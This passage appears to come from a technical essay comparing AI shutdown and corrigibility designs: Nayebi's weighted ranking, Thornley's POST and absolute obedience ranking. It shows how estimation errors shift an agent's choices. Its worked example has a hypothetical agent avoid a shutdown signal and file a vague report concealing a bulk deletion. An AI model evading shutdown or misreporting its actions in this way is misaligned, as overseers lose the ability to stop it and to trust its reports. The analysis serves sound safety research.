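Errors in learned scores have a similar effect. If the agent is equally obedient under all four plans but its estimates of obedience differ by a thousandth, those differences determine its choice regardless of the task scores. If the errors are random, so is the choice of plan, and the company loses about 4 points on average. Rounding the obedience scores would restore the ties, and Nayebi suggests similar rounding for the low-impact utility in the published version. But the designer then has to decide which differences in obedience are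 small enough to ignore.

### What each design still has to approximate

| Design | What the designer must still approximate | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's weighted ranking | All five utilities, including a list of abilities to protect, and the limit on task utility | One badly overrated plan can make the agent disobey |
| Thornley's POST | Task utility, what counts as shutdown, and roughly the best score for each length | The agent chooses one length more often, or pays to influence shutdown |
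| Absolute ranking | Task utility, obedience, and the chance of disobeying | Tiny differences in obedience scores override the task |

In the archive example, an agent that ranks obedience first and is certain it will obey gives every plan the same obedience score. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected Û, which is the vague report at 8.1, with an expected loss of 18 for the company. Ranking therefore makes the agent stop at D2 but doesn't remove its reason to avoid the signal at D1. POST removes that reason but allows a random choice at D2 if ignoring the signal has no downside for the agent.

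A designer could rank obedience first and apply Neutrality+ to the task. If the agent were certain to obey, it would report the bulk deletion openly and stop when staff objected. The company's expected loss would fall to 2, the same as with an exact ψ.
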